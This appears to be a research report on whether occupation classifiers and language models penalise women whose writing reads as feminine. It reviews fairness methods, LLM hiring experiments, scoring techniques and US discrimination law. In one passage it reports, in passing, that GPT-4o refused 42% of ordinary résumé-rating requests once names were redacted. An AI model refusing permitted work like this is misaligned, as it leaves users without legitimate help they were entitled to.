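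if p(x) < p(x′), then S(x) < S(x′)

If it does, thresholds can produce every optimal fair rule, so reordering people has no further benefit. If it doesn't, thresholds aren't enough.

Researchers often assume that, among equally fair models, the most accurate one is best. Favier and Calders (2024) prove in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* that this and similar assumptions imply that bias depends only on gender and does not change how people of the same gender rank against each other. If bias does take this form, many of the more complex fairness methods are unnecessary. Otherwise, researchers need methods designed for more complicated forms of bias.

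The theorem assumes that S is the best possible prediction from the biased data, so it doesn't cover ordinary errors by an imperfect model. It also assumes that the bias comes from the data, whereas the occupation labels in Bias in Bios are mostly correct. The order of scores can still be wrong. In the surgeon-or-nurse example, a woman whose biography contained the phrase could have slightly stronger evidence of being a surgeon than a woman whose biography didn't, and still get a much lower score.

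This particular error has a fairly clean remedy. Letting the classifier see gender removes the penalty on the phrase, and separate thresholds for women and men can then close the gap between them. A woman loses her place only if it depended on a guess about gender.

The remedy requires knowing each person's gender when the classifier is used, and some laws may not allow gender to affect the decision. It would probably also leave some of the correlation, since ρ stayed high for two of the three decoupled classifiers in Cheng and Mackey's experiments.

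### How much do existing methods reorder people?

To measure reordering, Goethals and colleagues compared each model's ranking before and after a fairness method, using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 0.78 means 89% of pairs kept their order, and a τ of zero means half did. The table shows results for two datasets. Adult is US census data used to predict high income, and Dutch is census data used to predict whether someone has a high-level occupation.

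| Method | Adult, women | Adult, men | Dutch, women | Dutch, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-processing (three methods) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Adversarial training | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Meta fair classifier | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Learned fair representations | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The disparate impact remover changes the training data and is meant to keep people in the same order within each group. The meta fair classifier trains a model to meet whichever fairness measure the user chooses. Learned fair representations re-encode each person's data to hide gender while keeping as much other information as possible.

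On these two datasets, learned fair representations made the order within each gender essentially random. The AUROC for predicting high income fell from 0.81 to 0.50 among women and from 0.83 to 0.51 among men. The method preserved more of the order on the other three datasets, where τ ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. When the order is random, an r_c near zero would be no achievement, because random scores aren't correlated with anything. Any test of a method for reducing r_c should therefore also report how well the scores still separate people within each gender.

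Reordering can also be an improvement. On the Adult data, adversarial training raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.83 among women and from 0.83 to 0.84 among men. Calculating the AUROC assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, so these figures would be misleading if the outcomes were biased.

One result is probably a technical error in which the scores were reversed. On data about law students, the meta fair classifier had a τ of −0.87 within one group and −0.74 within the other. Goethals and colleagues present this as an example of how random the effects can be, but the classifier's overall AUROC was 0.122, and reversing its scores would give 0.878, close to the original model's 0.882.

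All of these networks used default settings, and two training runs of the same network can also rank people differently. Training the original model twice would show how much of the reordering is noise. Kendall's correlation doesn't measure whether the people who moved up had more feminine profiles, so these results can't replace measuring r_c.

The choice of mitigation method affects who gains and who loses. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) found that methods with similar fairness and accuracy can behave very differently. They propose reporting how many people each method affects, in which direction, and which subgroups it neglects. For occupation classifiers, natural subgroups to include would be people in the lowest, middle and highest thirds of the femininity score.

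### Order preservation as a virtue and as the problem

Lipton and colleagues see it as an advantage that separate thresholds preserve the order of people within each group. They call this "rational ordering", meaning that people more likely to merit a yes come before others in their group. Baumann uses the same idea to define within-group fairness, which a rule violates if it rejects someone but accepts a person in the same group who is less likely to merit a yes. According to Cheng and Mackey, post-processing leaves social norm bias untouched because it preserves this order.

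Kim and colleagues go furthest in preserving the original order, by adding a training penalty for departing from it. They tested a version on the Adult data with a neural network trained to give women and men positive predictions at similar rates. Without the penalty, 13 women lost a positive prediction and 86 men gained one, both contrary to the method's purpose. With it, 18 women lost one and 28 men gained one. Accuracy was 0.837 without the penalty and 0.839 with it. The penalty reduced the total number of these changes by more than half, but only because fewer men gained a positive prediction, while slightly more women lost one.

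For an occupation classifier with social norm bias, such a penalty would protect the bias, because r_c depends only on the order.

The two positions make different assumptions about the original scores. Rational ordering is justified only if a higher score means a higher probability. This was true in the hiring simulation, where the original classifier used only experience. Cheng and Mackey assume that a fair classifier's scores should have no association with gender norms, which holds only if femininity provides no real information about the job.

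But they would probably agree about the hair example. Rejecting an experienced woman for her short hair and scoring a surgeon lower for her feminine writing are both penalties for something irrelevant to the job. They disagree about a method only when nobody knows why the original scores differ. Comparing women in the same specialty, or rewriting biographies while keeping the facts, would help explain the difference before anyone chooses a method.

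### Deleting gendered words

Developers could remove the gendered wording instead of adjusting the scores. Parasurama and Sedoc tested progressively larger removals on their 709,000 résumés. After removing names, gendered words and hobbies, they deleted the words that their BigBird model relied on most to predict gender, starting with the top 100 and ending with the top 40,000.

| Predictive words deleted | AUROC for predicting gender |
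|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 5,000 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 |

They also trained a screening model to predict which applicants had received a callback. Deleting words didn't hurt this model until roughly 10,000 were gone and the AUROC for gender had fallen to about 0.7. Deleting more made it worse, and it was useless by the time gender was almost undetectable.

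The table probably makes deletion look more effective than it is. Parasurama and Sedoc didn't retrain the gender model after each step, so it couldn't learn to use the hints that remained. The drop in screening accuracy is also hard to interpret. If recruiters had preferred men, accuracy would have dropped partly because the screening model no longer reproduced that preference.

They didn't measure whether deletion makes scores less dependent on femininity. It should help if it removes most of the hints about gender, but partial deletion can make the remaining hints more useful to the classifier, as scrubbing does. Deletion can also remove facts about the job. Deleting "pediatric", for example, would hide a paediatric surgeon's specialty.

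A quicker alternative, using word embeddings adjusted to remove the difference between male and female words, lowered the AUROC only from 0.68 to 0.67.

### Scoring only job-relevant facts

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, take the opposite approach and choose what information to keep. They studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Ordinary text embeddings of the applications predicted gender almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996, and the AUROC was still 0.813 after they removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender.

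The researchers then worked with admissions staff to list 396 features that matter for admission, such as coursework, grades and work experience. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored each application on these features, and a simple model predicted the admissions score from those feature scores. The AUROC for gender fell to 0.617.

To test the approach, they treated the real admissions scores as correct and added an artificial advantage for men to the training data. With ordinary embeddings and the largest advantage, almost no women remained in the top 20% of applicants. With the chosen features, swapping the gender cues in an application barely changed its predicted score. The top 20% also had more women and higher real scores than under any other method tested.

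The study also shows how removing an association with gender can harm women. Before the researchers added any bias, the ordinary embedding model scored applications presented as women's 0.64 ± 0.56 points higher than those presented as men's, on a scale of 4 to 20. The admissions staff showed no clear preference for either gender once the researchers accounted for the 396 features. Isley and colleagues suggest that gender was a proxy for real qualifications that the embeddings had missed. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application removed the advantage, and fewer qualified women reached the top.

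An occupation classifier could score people from a similar list of degrees, employers, procedures and specialties. A surgeon's warm writing style or a mention of her husband could not then directly lower her score. Differences in specialty would remain, so r_c might not reach zero, but the remaining correlation would mostly reflect the work.

Nobody has tested this on r_c. The experiment changed explicit signs of gender, such as names and pronouns, but not writing style. The language model that scores the features could still respond to style, for example by rating the same experience lower when an applicant describes it modestly. Biased training data can also give a legitimate feature too little weight. If women do more public service and past decisions undervalued women, a model trained on those decisions may undervalue public service.

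### Penalising the correlation itself

Cheng and Mackey leave methods for reducing the correlation to future work, and a search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that penalises r_c directly. One obstacle is that most fair-ranking methods assume a few distinct groups, while femininity is a matter of degree. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026), which proposes a ranking method for continuous attributes, describes fair ranking with such attributes as "still largely unexplored".

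The penalty itself would be easy to write down. CoCL already penalises a covariance with name embeddings, and a version for social norm bias could be

training loss = prediction error + λ × average over occupations of [Cov(score, femininity)]²

with each covariance calculated among women who really have the occupation. A second term would do the same for men. Squaring matters because it penalises a preference for feminine writing as much as one for masculine writing. Covariance replaces Spearman's correlation because ranks change in jumps, which makes them hard to use in training. It can miss curved relations, but *Fair Bubble Sort* cites earlier work based on the Rényi maximum correlation, which is zero only if two quantities are completely independent.

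A classifier trained this way would learn to avoid relying on one norm scorer's measure of femininity, but it could still respond to gendered wording that the scorer misses. Developers would need to test it with scorers they hadn't used in training. The correlation estimates would also be very noisy in occupations with few women, so the penalty there could mostly fit chance patterns.

The more serious risk is that the penalty applies to differences in job content as well as style. If women who are paediatric surgeons have higher femininity scores and lower surgeon scores than orthopaedic surgeons, the penalty will push the classifier to raise their surgeon scores relative to those of the orthopaedic surgeons. That may correct a mistake if the aim is to find surgeons of any kind, but it would be unfair to the orthopaedic surgeons if the job requires their experience. Calculating the covariance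 within each specialty would avoid this, but the groups would be smaller and the specialty labels would need to be reliable.

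## Do today's language models favour gender-typical candidates?

The evidence doesn't yet show whether today's language models favour gender-typical candidates. Several studies from 2026 ran language models on the Bias in Bios dataset, but they compared women with men and didn't measure which women score higher than other women. Hiring experiments often find a modest preference for women, which could exist alongside a penalty for women whose writing is more feminine. The newest model that Cheng and Mackey tested was BERT, from 2018, so its weak and uncertain correlations are a poor guide to current systems. Testing current models for this would take fairly little work, although scores from language models have problems of their own.

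### Group measures on Bias in Bios

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, had GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, score biographies for all 28 occupations. They used the "professor" scores to calculate the AUROC separately for women and men. For women, the AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of a female professor and a woman from another occupation, in which the model scores the professor higher. The two AUROCs differed by about 0.02 to 0.045, so the model ordered roughly two to five more pairs in every hundred correctly for one gender than for the other. The formula subtracts the women's AUROC from the men's, which suggests that the model did better on men.

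This comes closer to the within-occupation correlation r_c than a TPR gap does, because it compares women's scores only with other women's. But it doesn't account for how feminine each biography is. AUROC could be lower for women because professors with feminine biographies score low, or because women's biographies contain less about their research. Professor is also a poor occupation in which to look for social norm bias, since Cheng and Mackey's correlations for women professors were all close to zero.

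In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, each of the 16 open models assigned one occupation to each biography. To calculate a model's gap, the paper takes the absolute difference between the share of women and the share of men whom the model assigns to each occupation, then adds up these differences and halves the total. A gap of 23.5% means the model would have to change its prediction for 23.5% of the women to give them the same mix of occupations as the men. The table shows four of the models.

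| Model | Accuracy | Gap in predicted occupations |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 28.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8% | 20.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | 74.6% | 23.5% |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8% | 28.7% |

The model with the smallest gap misclassifies 71% of the biographies. The study's selection rule scores each model by its accuracy minus the gap times a chosen weight, and it ranks this model first when the weight is above about five. A small gap may therefore only mean that a model is bad at recognising occupations.

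*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* examined what happens when a language model trains on its own writing. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, a biography and two related occupations, such as nurse and physician, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two occupations. The TPR-based gap was 10.32 for the original model and 13.18 after training on human-written biographies. The researchers then had the model complete real biographies from their first 30 tokens, trained it on those completions and repeated the process. After four rounds the gap was 20.37, while accuracy had fallen only slightly, from 83.4% for the original model to 81.9%.

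Since the formula leaves out the square root, these gaps are informative only when compared with each other. The increase also didn't always last. When the model wrote whole biographies from three examples, the gap peaked at 18.82 in the second round and fell to 13.45 by the fifth, when accuracy was down to 71.7%. Still, the results suggest that machine-written biographies can strengthen a model's association between gender and occupation before its accuracy drops much.

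### A preference for women says little about differences among women

Most hiring tests give a model the same résumé under different names. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, did this with 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, 12 pairs of male and female names and five models. The résumés came from finance and healthcare, and the models rated each candidate from 1 to 10 for jobs such as finance manager, doctor, secretary and nurse. Candidates with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average (95% interval 0.12 to 0.20). The preference was strongest in GPT-4o and wasn't statistically significant in Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models to ignore gender made little difference.

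Older models showed a similar preference, but it depended on what they were asked. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 and found that the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, but most of them recommended lower pay for women.

An invented example shows why these results don't answer the question about gender norms. Suppose three résumés describe equally good surgeons in different styles, and a model rates each one under both kinds of name:

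| Résumé | Femininity score | Rating with a man's name | Rating with a woman's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 8.00 | 8.16 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 7.50 | 7.66 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 7.00 | 7.16 |

A name-swapping test would show a 0.16-point preference for women, but it would miss the one-point gap in ratings between the least and most feminine résumés, which is six times as large. Among the women, ratings fall as femininity rises, with a rank correlation of −1.

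Hoffstedde and colleagues also found that the preference almost disappeared when they replaced the names with a neutral marker. This may sound like good evidence for anonymising applications, but the design makes the result almost inevitable. The "male" and "female" versions of each résumé differ only in the name, so without it they are the same text. Real women and men write different résumés, and removing their names leaves those differences in place. (Anonymising also had a practical cost, since GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests with redacted names.)

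A model can also favour women overall and still reproduce occupational stereotypes. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers release a copy from each stage of training. They asked each copy to write stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying anyone's gender. The odds of a female character were 2.3 times the base model's after the first stage of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and 3.1 times the base model's after the last. If the base model made 20% of the characters in an occupation female, a 3.1-fold increase in the odds would raise this to about 44%.

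Post-training made female characters more common across occupations, but the base model's stereotyped differences between occupations remained. It could likewise raise r_c by the same amount in every occupation, which would leave the cross-occupation correlation ρ unchanged.

### Changing the job advert

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* varied the employer's text as well as the name, and women's average rating rose more than men's when the advert used communal rather than agentic language. The job titles also differed. An agentic advert might be for a "Regional Director" and a communal one for a "Patient Care Coordinator", so the researchers repeated the test with the title or the description alone. With only the description, the difference in ratings between communal and agentic adverts was 0.69 points for women and 0.28 for men. With only the title, neither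 difference was significant.

The study doesn't directly test whether the effect is larger for women, but its effect sizes allow a rough test. The effect for women is larger than the effect for men by about 1.8 standard errors using the original ratings, and by about 2.8 after adjusting for some models giving higher ratings overall. The difference is therefore probably real, although the calculation treats all the ratings as independent even though six models rated the same 40 adverts.

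Most of the asymmetry comes from the communal adverts, where women scored 0.42 points higher than men. They scored only 0.13 points lower with agentic adverts. So these models mainly seem to favour women for jobs described in feminine terms.

The candidates' profiles in this experiment were identical apart from the stated gender, so no woman appeared more feminine than another. The experiment therefore measures whether a model rates women higher for some adverts than for others, while r_c measures whether it favours some women over others for the same occupation. A model could show either effect without the other. For example, it might rate all women higher for communal jobs regardless of how they write, or penalise feminine writing equally whatever the advert's wording.

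### Gender in anonymised résumés

When names are missing, a model can reward gender-typical writing only if it responds to wording associated with gender. There is some evidence that models link certain words to gender. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* had Llama 3.1 guess a person's gender from a single adjective in sentences such as "The gender of this sensitive person is". The guesses were most lopsided for "gentle", "nurturing", "sensitive", "soft" and "sweet". These words are close to what people usually mean by feminine norms, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses them when it rates a candidate.

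Language models can also put signs of gender into a résumé. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names, half of them women's. Several language models then wrote a German résumé for each of the 1,200 combinations. Each profile's qualifications were the same under every name, so systematic differences between the women's and men's résumés had to come from the names.

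The researchers deleted the names and personal details and converted gendered job titles to a common form. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the remaining words whether the name had been a woman's or a man's. They tested it on profiles that it hadn't seen in training:

| Model that wrote the résumés | AUROC for recovering gender |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.915 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.900 |
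| Qwen3-8B | 0.754 |

The strongest clue to a candidate's gender was "Fachkraft", a neutral German word for a specialist, which appeared more often in résumés written for women. GPT-4o-mini used the gendered forms "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" mostly for men, so they still indicated a man even after the researchers had merged them into one word. Qwen3-8B also associated "sport" and "results-oriented" with men. Across the models, however, agentic and communal language did not differ consistently between men and women.

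These clues come mostly from German grammar and the models' habits, and are little evidence of how women and men behave. A femininity score trained on these résumés would still count them, just as it counts a mention of a women's college. A screening model that learned that "Fachkraft" was more common in résumés for female-dominated jobs could penalise an engineering applicant for the word, even though the applicant may never have chosen it. Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants who use a language model leave their names out of the prompt. They also warn that being able to recover gender from a résumé isn't direct evidence of discrimination in hiring.

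Varying the candidate's own text would test whether such clues change ratings. Leininger and colleagues cite 2026 work by Tan and colleagues, in which subtle social and cultural markers in anonymised résumés still led to demographic disparities in language models' hiring decisions. Hoffstedde and colleagues likewise cite evidence that hobbies and references to languages can introduce bias after names are removed. This evidence is closer to social norm bias than name-swapping is, because the clues are in the text. But a disparity between groups could arise even if a model treated everyone within a group alike.

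To measure differences among women, a test would keep the stated gender fixed and change only the gendered details. For example, it could list either netball or rugby as a hobby on a woman's résumé, or add or remove hedges such as "I think" in her interview answers. An employer may have a legitimate reason to prefer clear answers, so hedging needs some care. The test should make the same changes for men as a comparison.

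### Getting scores from a language model

The rank correlations need a score for how likely each woman is to have her true occupation. If a model's software gives access to the probabilities of its next tokens, one way is to calculate how likely it is to answer with each occupation's name. A name may consist of several tokens, w₁, w₂ and so on, so its log-probability after biography x is

ℓ(c | x) = log P(w₁ | x) + log P(w₂ | x, w₁) + …

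The score is then the name's probability divided by the total for all 28 names:

score(c | x) = exp(ℓ(c | x)) / [exp(ℓ(1 | x)) + … + exp(ℓ(28 | x))]

If there were only three occupations, with log-probabilities of −0.4 for surgeon, −1.5 for physician and −3.0 for nurse, the scores would be 0.71, 0.24 and 0.05. Gadhia and colleagues use the same formula to classify the gender of a story's main character, but apply it to only the first token of each label. Using only the first token would be risky for occupations, because names such as "paralegal" and "pastor" could begin with the same token.

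A model may also favour some occupation names regardless of the text, perhaps because they are shorter or more common. Favouring "nurse" over "physician" can change the order of the surgeon scores, as can happen when a system adjusts scores and then rescales them.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* avoids this problem by offering only two occupations. It also randomises their order, since models can favour whichever comes first. But the result then depends on the alternative occupation, because feminine wording should reduce a surgeon's chance of being classified correctly more when the alternative is "nurse" than when it is a less female-dominated occupation.

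Many commercial models return only text, so the other option is to ask the model for the scores. Hartmann and colleagues asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 for each of the 28 occupations, with the numbers adding up to 100. They fixed the answer format and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. They stored the scores with each person's gender and true occupation. Anyone with that file would only need to add a femininity score for each biography to calculate r_c for all 28 occupations.

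The biographies in that experiment appear to have kept their pronouns. The correlation could be stronger if pronouns and other explicit gender markers were removed, since hiding gender can lead a model to give more weight to feminine wording. Testing the biographies with and without these markers would show whether removing them makes social norm bias worse.

Measuring r_c with a standard error of about 0.05 takes 400 women per occupation, so 28 occupations would need at most 11,200 biographies. This is a modest number compared with the 43,200 requests Hoffstedde and colleagues made for their experiment. Hartmann and colleagues developed a method that estimated the AUROC gap to within 0.02 after about 340 requests, compared with 1,748 for ordinary stratified sampling. But it chooses the biographies that are most informative about that gap, so a rank correlation calculated on them could be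 misleading.

### Ties and prompts

Stated scores are likely to produce many ties, because a model may give the same high number to every clear case. If 120 of 200 women surgeons get a score of 95, about 36% of all pairs of women are tied. The correlation then depends mostly on the less certain cases. Averaging the scores from several differently worded prompts would break many ties, and a report should state how many remain. The 1 to 10 ratings used in hiring tests are even coarser.

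Models that write out their reasoning before they answer present a similar difficulty. The reasoning has usually settled on an occupation before the model gives its answer, so the probability of that answer may be close to 1 for nearly everyone. A researcher could instead run the model 20 times on each biography and use the share of runs that name the right occupation. If nearly every run on a biography gives the same answer, a better method is to compare the share of women whose occupation the model names correctly in each third of the femininity scores.

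Prompts can change the size and direction of a measured bias, as well as the precision of the measurement. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite research in which small changes to a prompt reversed the direction of a bias. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, the difference between communal and agentic adverts for women was 0.82 points when the models acted as recruiters, but 0.12 points when they acted as job seekers and rated their own interest in the job.

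Results from a single prompt are therefore weak evidence about a model in general. Researchers should write several prompts before seeing any results, calculate r_c for each and report the whole range. A company that already uses a model for hiring has an easier task, since it can test the exact prompt its system uses.

### Has the model already seen the biographies?

The biographies in Bias in Bios come from Common Crawl, and developers commonly train language models on the same kind of data. Many models were probably trained on some of these pages, including the opening sentence that names the person's occupation. A model that has memorized a page can give the right occupation without using the rest of the text.

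Memorisation could distort r_c in either direction. If a model had memorised information about every woman in the dataset, the correlation would mostly reflect noise. The correlation would be more misleading if the model had memorised information about only the best-known women. Suppose the biographies of well-known female surgeons are full of prizes and clinical trials, and so get low femininity scores. These women would get high surgeon scores because of memorisation, and r_c would be negative even if the model did not favour masculine writing.

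One check is to give the model the shortened biography and ask for the missing opening sentence. If it produces the person's name, the page was probably in its training data, though failing to produce the name doesn't prove that it wasn't. Another check is to replace identifying details, such as the names of hospitals and universities, with similar ones and see whether the scores fall.

The cleanest solution is to collect biographies published after the model's training ended, but language models probably wrote or edited many of them. As the German résumés show, such text can contain signs of gender that depend on which model wrote it, and a norm scorer trained on biographies from 2014 to 2018 wouldn't detect them. Researchers would need to train new norm scorers on the new biographies.

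## Who could be harmed, and would hiring law or a required audit detect it?

The people most at risk are women in male-dominated occupations whose texts read as feminine, because low scores may keep recruiters from finding them. Men who write in a similar way face the same risk from a classifier trained on scrubbed text. But nobody has yet traced a lost job to this bias. The usual audits would probably miss it because they compare women with men. US courts have sometimes protected individuals even when their group's overall results looked fair, but those cases only partly fit this problem.

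### From a low score to a lost job

Cheng and Mackey describe two possible harms. Representational harm occurs when people become invisible in their own occupation, as when a search engine labels a woman scientist a teacher. Allocational harm occurs when people lose opportunities, for example because a recruiter never contacts them. They say only that the bias "may lead to" these harms, which is fair because they tested biographies and didn't observe hiring. The Twitter complaints about women scientists suggest that such mislabelling happens, but not that feminine wording causes it.

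Several things have to happen before a woman loses a job this way:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feminine wording lowers her score | Simple classifiers show the correlation, but part of it may reflect the content of her work |
| The lower score changes her label or rank | This follows if she is near a cut-off or the recruiter sorts by score, but nobody has measured how often it happens |
| A recruiter relies on the result | Recruiters use software to find and rank people, but there is no direct evidence that it includes a biography classifier |
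| She misses a job she would otherwise have got | Assumed |

*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) divides hiring into sourcing (finding candidates), screening, selection and the later evaluation of employees. Occupation classifiers fit best into sourcing, where mistakes are hard to notice because a surgeon who doesn't appear in a recruiter's search never learns about it, while a rejected applicant at least knows that she applied. Decisions at each stage also become data for the other stages, so a later model could learn from the omission.

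Human review seems an unreliable safeguard, though a recruiter might correct some mistakes. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés using simulated AI recommendations that favoured some racial groups. Participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. They could see the candidates, but a recruiter can't reconsider someone the software has left out.

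Candidates can also get around the software through a referral. The hiring researcher Prasanna Parasurama says that a referral raises the odds of an interview by 200 to 300 percent (Emory Goizueta Business School, *Should We Permit AI to Determine Gender and Race from Resumes*, 2024). A low score therefore probably matters most to people who have no one to refer them.

Parasurama, Ghose and Ipeirotis matched public LinkedIn profiles with hiring data from IT firms and found that recruiters were more likely to contact women than men. The women they contacted were at least as likely to get an interview and an offer as the men they contacted. This suggests that online sourcing doesn't shut out women as a group, but it doesn't show which women the recruiters contacted.

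### Employers' treatment of women and men

In an audit study of hiring, researchers send employers fictitious applications and vary the applicant's gender. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 such studies from the United States, covering 243,202 applications. It found no significant gender discrimination overall, but an occupation's mix of women and men predicted the direction of the bias.

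Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, found the same pattern in more than 70 experiments from over 26 countries. According to the summary in *Gender equity in hiring*, they found that being a woman can be a disadvantage in male-dominated occupations and tends to be an advantage in female-dominated ones. The average does not show this difference. Across 57 studies, being a woman raises the callback rate by 1.2 percentage points (*Supplementary Materials for Gender composition predicts gender bias*).

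Women's disadvantage in male-dominated jobs may be shrinking. In *On the trajectory of discrimination*, Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues examined 85 field audits from 1976 to 2020 and found that discrimination against women in male-typed and balanced jobs had declined. For *Gender discrimination in hiring* (2021), Ahmed, Granberg and Khanna sent more than 3,200 applications to Swedish employers. They found no significant difference in positive responses between women and men in male-dominated or mixed occupations, but in female-dominated ones men were about half as likely as women to get a positive response.

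The pattern across occupations in audit studies resembles the one behind a positive cross-occupation correlation ρ, but these studies compare a woman with a man, while ρ depends on differences among women.

### Do employers penalise femininity or reward it?

Psychologists have two theories about differences among women, and they make opposite predictions. Heilman, Caleo and Manzi (2023) review both in *Women at Work*. Under the "lack of fit" account, people think of women as warm and helpful and of male-dominated jobs as needing drive and independence, so they expect women to do badly in those jobs. The more feminine a woman seems, the worse she seems to fit. For example, evaluators saw mothers as less assertive and ambitious than other women applying for jobs, and this affected how competent they thought the mothers were. Evaluators also rated attractive women as less qualified for traditionally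 male jobs than less attractive women. Both differences have the same direction as a negative within-occupation correlation r_c.

The other theory is about norms for how women should behave. People may dislike a woman who does not seem warm enough, and penalise her for it even in a job that calls for toughness.

In *Covering in Cover Letters*, He and Kang (2021) found evidence for the second theory in three studies. They counted words from published lists of feminine terms, such as "supportive" and "understanding".

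- **Real cover letters.** Among 139 women, each extra percentage point of feminine words multiplied the odds of having got the job by about 1.45. This is a large change in wording, since feminine words made up only about 1.5% of a typical woman's letter in the third study. There was no significant relationship among 118 men.
- **Business school admissions.** A Canadian university asked 1,215 applicants to describe themselves in three to five words. Each extra feminine word multiplied women's odds of an interview by 1.69 and men's by 0.67.
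- **An experiment.** Students rewrote their cover letters for one of three assistant jobs, and 360 people with hiring experience rated a selection of the letters. On a seven-point scale of how hireable the applicants seemed, women with more feminine letters averaged 4.63 and women with less feminine letters 4.15. The difference for men wasn't significant.

The first two studies are correlational, so women who used fewer feminine words may have differed in other ways. The experiment used only two to five letters for each combination of job, gender and style, and those letters also differed in content. All three jobs were assistant roles, where warmth may be an advantage. He and Kang conclude that the penalty applies whatever the job's gender mix, because they found no significant difference between jobs. But the studies may have been too small to detect one.

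Parasurama, Sedoc and Ghose come closest to measuring r_c for human employers in *Gendered Information in Resumes and its Role in Hiring Bias*, which is described on Parasurama's research page. They trained a model to predict gender from anonymised résumés and used it to measure how far each résumé departed from the applicant's stated gender. In hiring data from technology firms, women with more masculine résumés were less likely to get a callback, after controlling for job-relevant characteristics. Word lists like those of He and Kang underestimated the effect. The abstract does not report the effect's size.

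This is the reverse of what Cheng and Mackey found for male-dominated occupations, possibly because the models were trained on different data. An occupation classifier learns who holds a job, so signs of being a woman count against "software engineer". A model trained on callbacks learns what recruiters prefer, so if they prefer women with feminine résumés, the model may favour those women too. An audit should therefore look for a preference in either direction.

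It also makes advising applicants difficult. A woman who removes feminine wording might do better with the software but worse with the hiring manager. He and Kang found that women already adapt their wording to the job. Those rewriting a letter for the IT job used fewer feminine words (1.31%) than those applying to be an administrative assistant (1.56%).

### Language differences and pay

*The Resume Paradox* (Minot, Maier and colleagues, 2023) compared the words in women's and men's résumés within each US occupation, using a collection of more than 200 million résumés. It measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each word's frequency in the two sets with its average frequency across both. Pay gaps were smaller in occupations where the résumés differed more (the correlation between the difference and women's pay as a percentage of men's was 0.34). After controls,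 doubling the difference was associated with a 5.1% rise in that percentage.

The study can't show that women gain by writing differently from men, though this result might suggest it. It compares occupations, and its pay figures are national medians, not the earnings of the people who wrote the résumés. The women who wrote most like men could still earn the most within every occupation.

Many of the differences also concern the work itself. Women lawyers more often used words about family law, and men more often used words about intellectual property and personal injury. A separate measure of gendered language explained about 6% of the variation in relative pay on its own, but no additional variation in the full model. The study therefore doesn't contradict social norm bias, but it gives reason not to assume that sounding different from men always lowers women's pay.

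### Sex stereotyping in US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by sex. In Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins (1989), Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm. One partner called her "macho", and another advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. The Supreme Court accepted such remarks as evidence of sex discrimination. Four justices wrote that employers may not insist that women match a stereotype of their sex.

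Hopkins lost her promotion for seeming too masculine, while these classifiers tend to penalise women surgeons for seeming too feminine. The principle from her case could plausibly cover both. The bigger difficulty is that Hopkins's colleagues had views about how a woman should behave, whereas a classifier trained on scrubbed text has no such rule and would give a man with the same biography the same score. An employer could argue that this isn't different treatment by sex.

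Phillips v. Martin Marietta (1971) suggests that argument would be weaker if a classifier penalised women but not men for feminine wording. Martin Marietta refused to hire women with pre-school children but hired men who had them. Women made up 75% to 80% of the people hired for the job, yet the Supreme Court held that the company couldn't have one policy for mothers and another for fathers. The possibility of a similar difference in a classifier is a good reason to calculate r_c for both women and men.

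### A balanced total is not a defence

Title VII also covers disparate impact, where a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group and the employer can't justify it as job-related. Connecticut v. Teal (1982) concerned a written test that state employees had to pass before being considered for promotion:

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
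| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted in the end | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 1.70 |

The state argued that the final result favoured Black candidates, so the test had done no harm. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that Title VII protects individuals, and that promoting some Black employees didn't compensate others for a discriminatory test.

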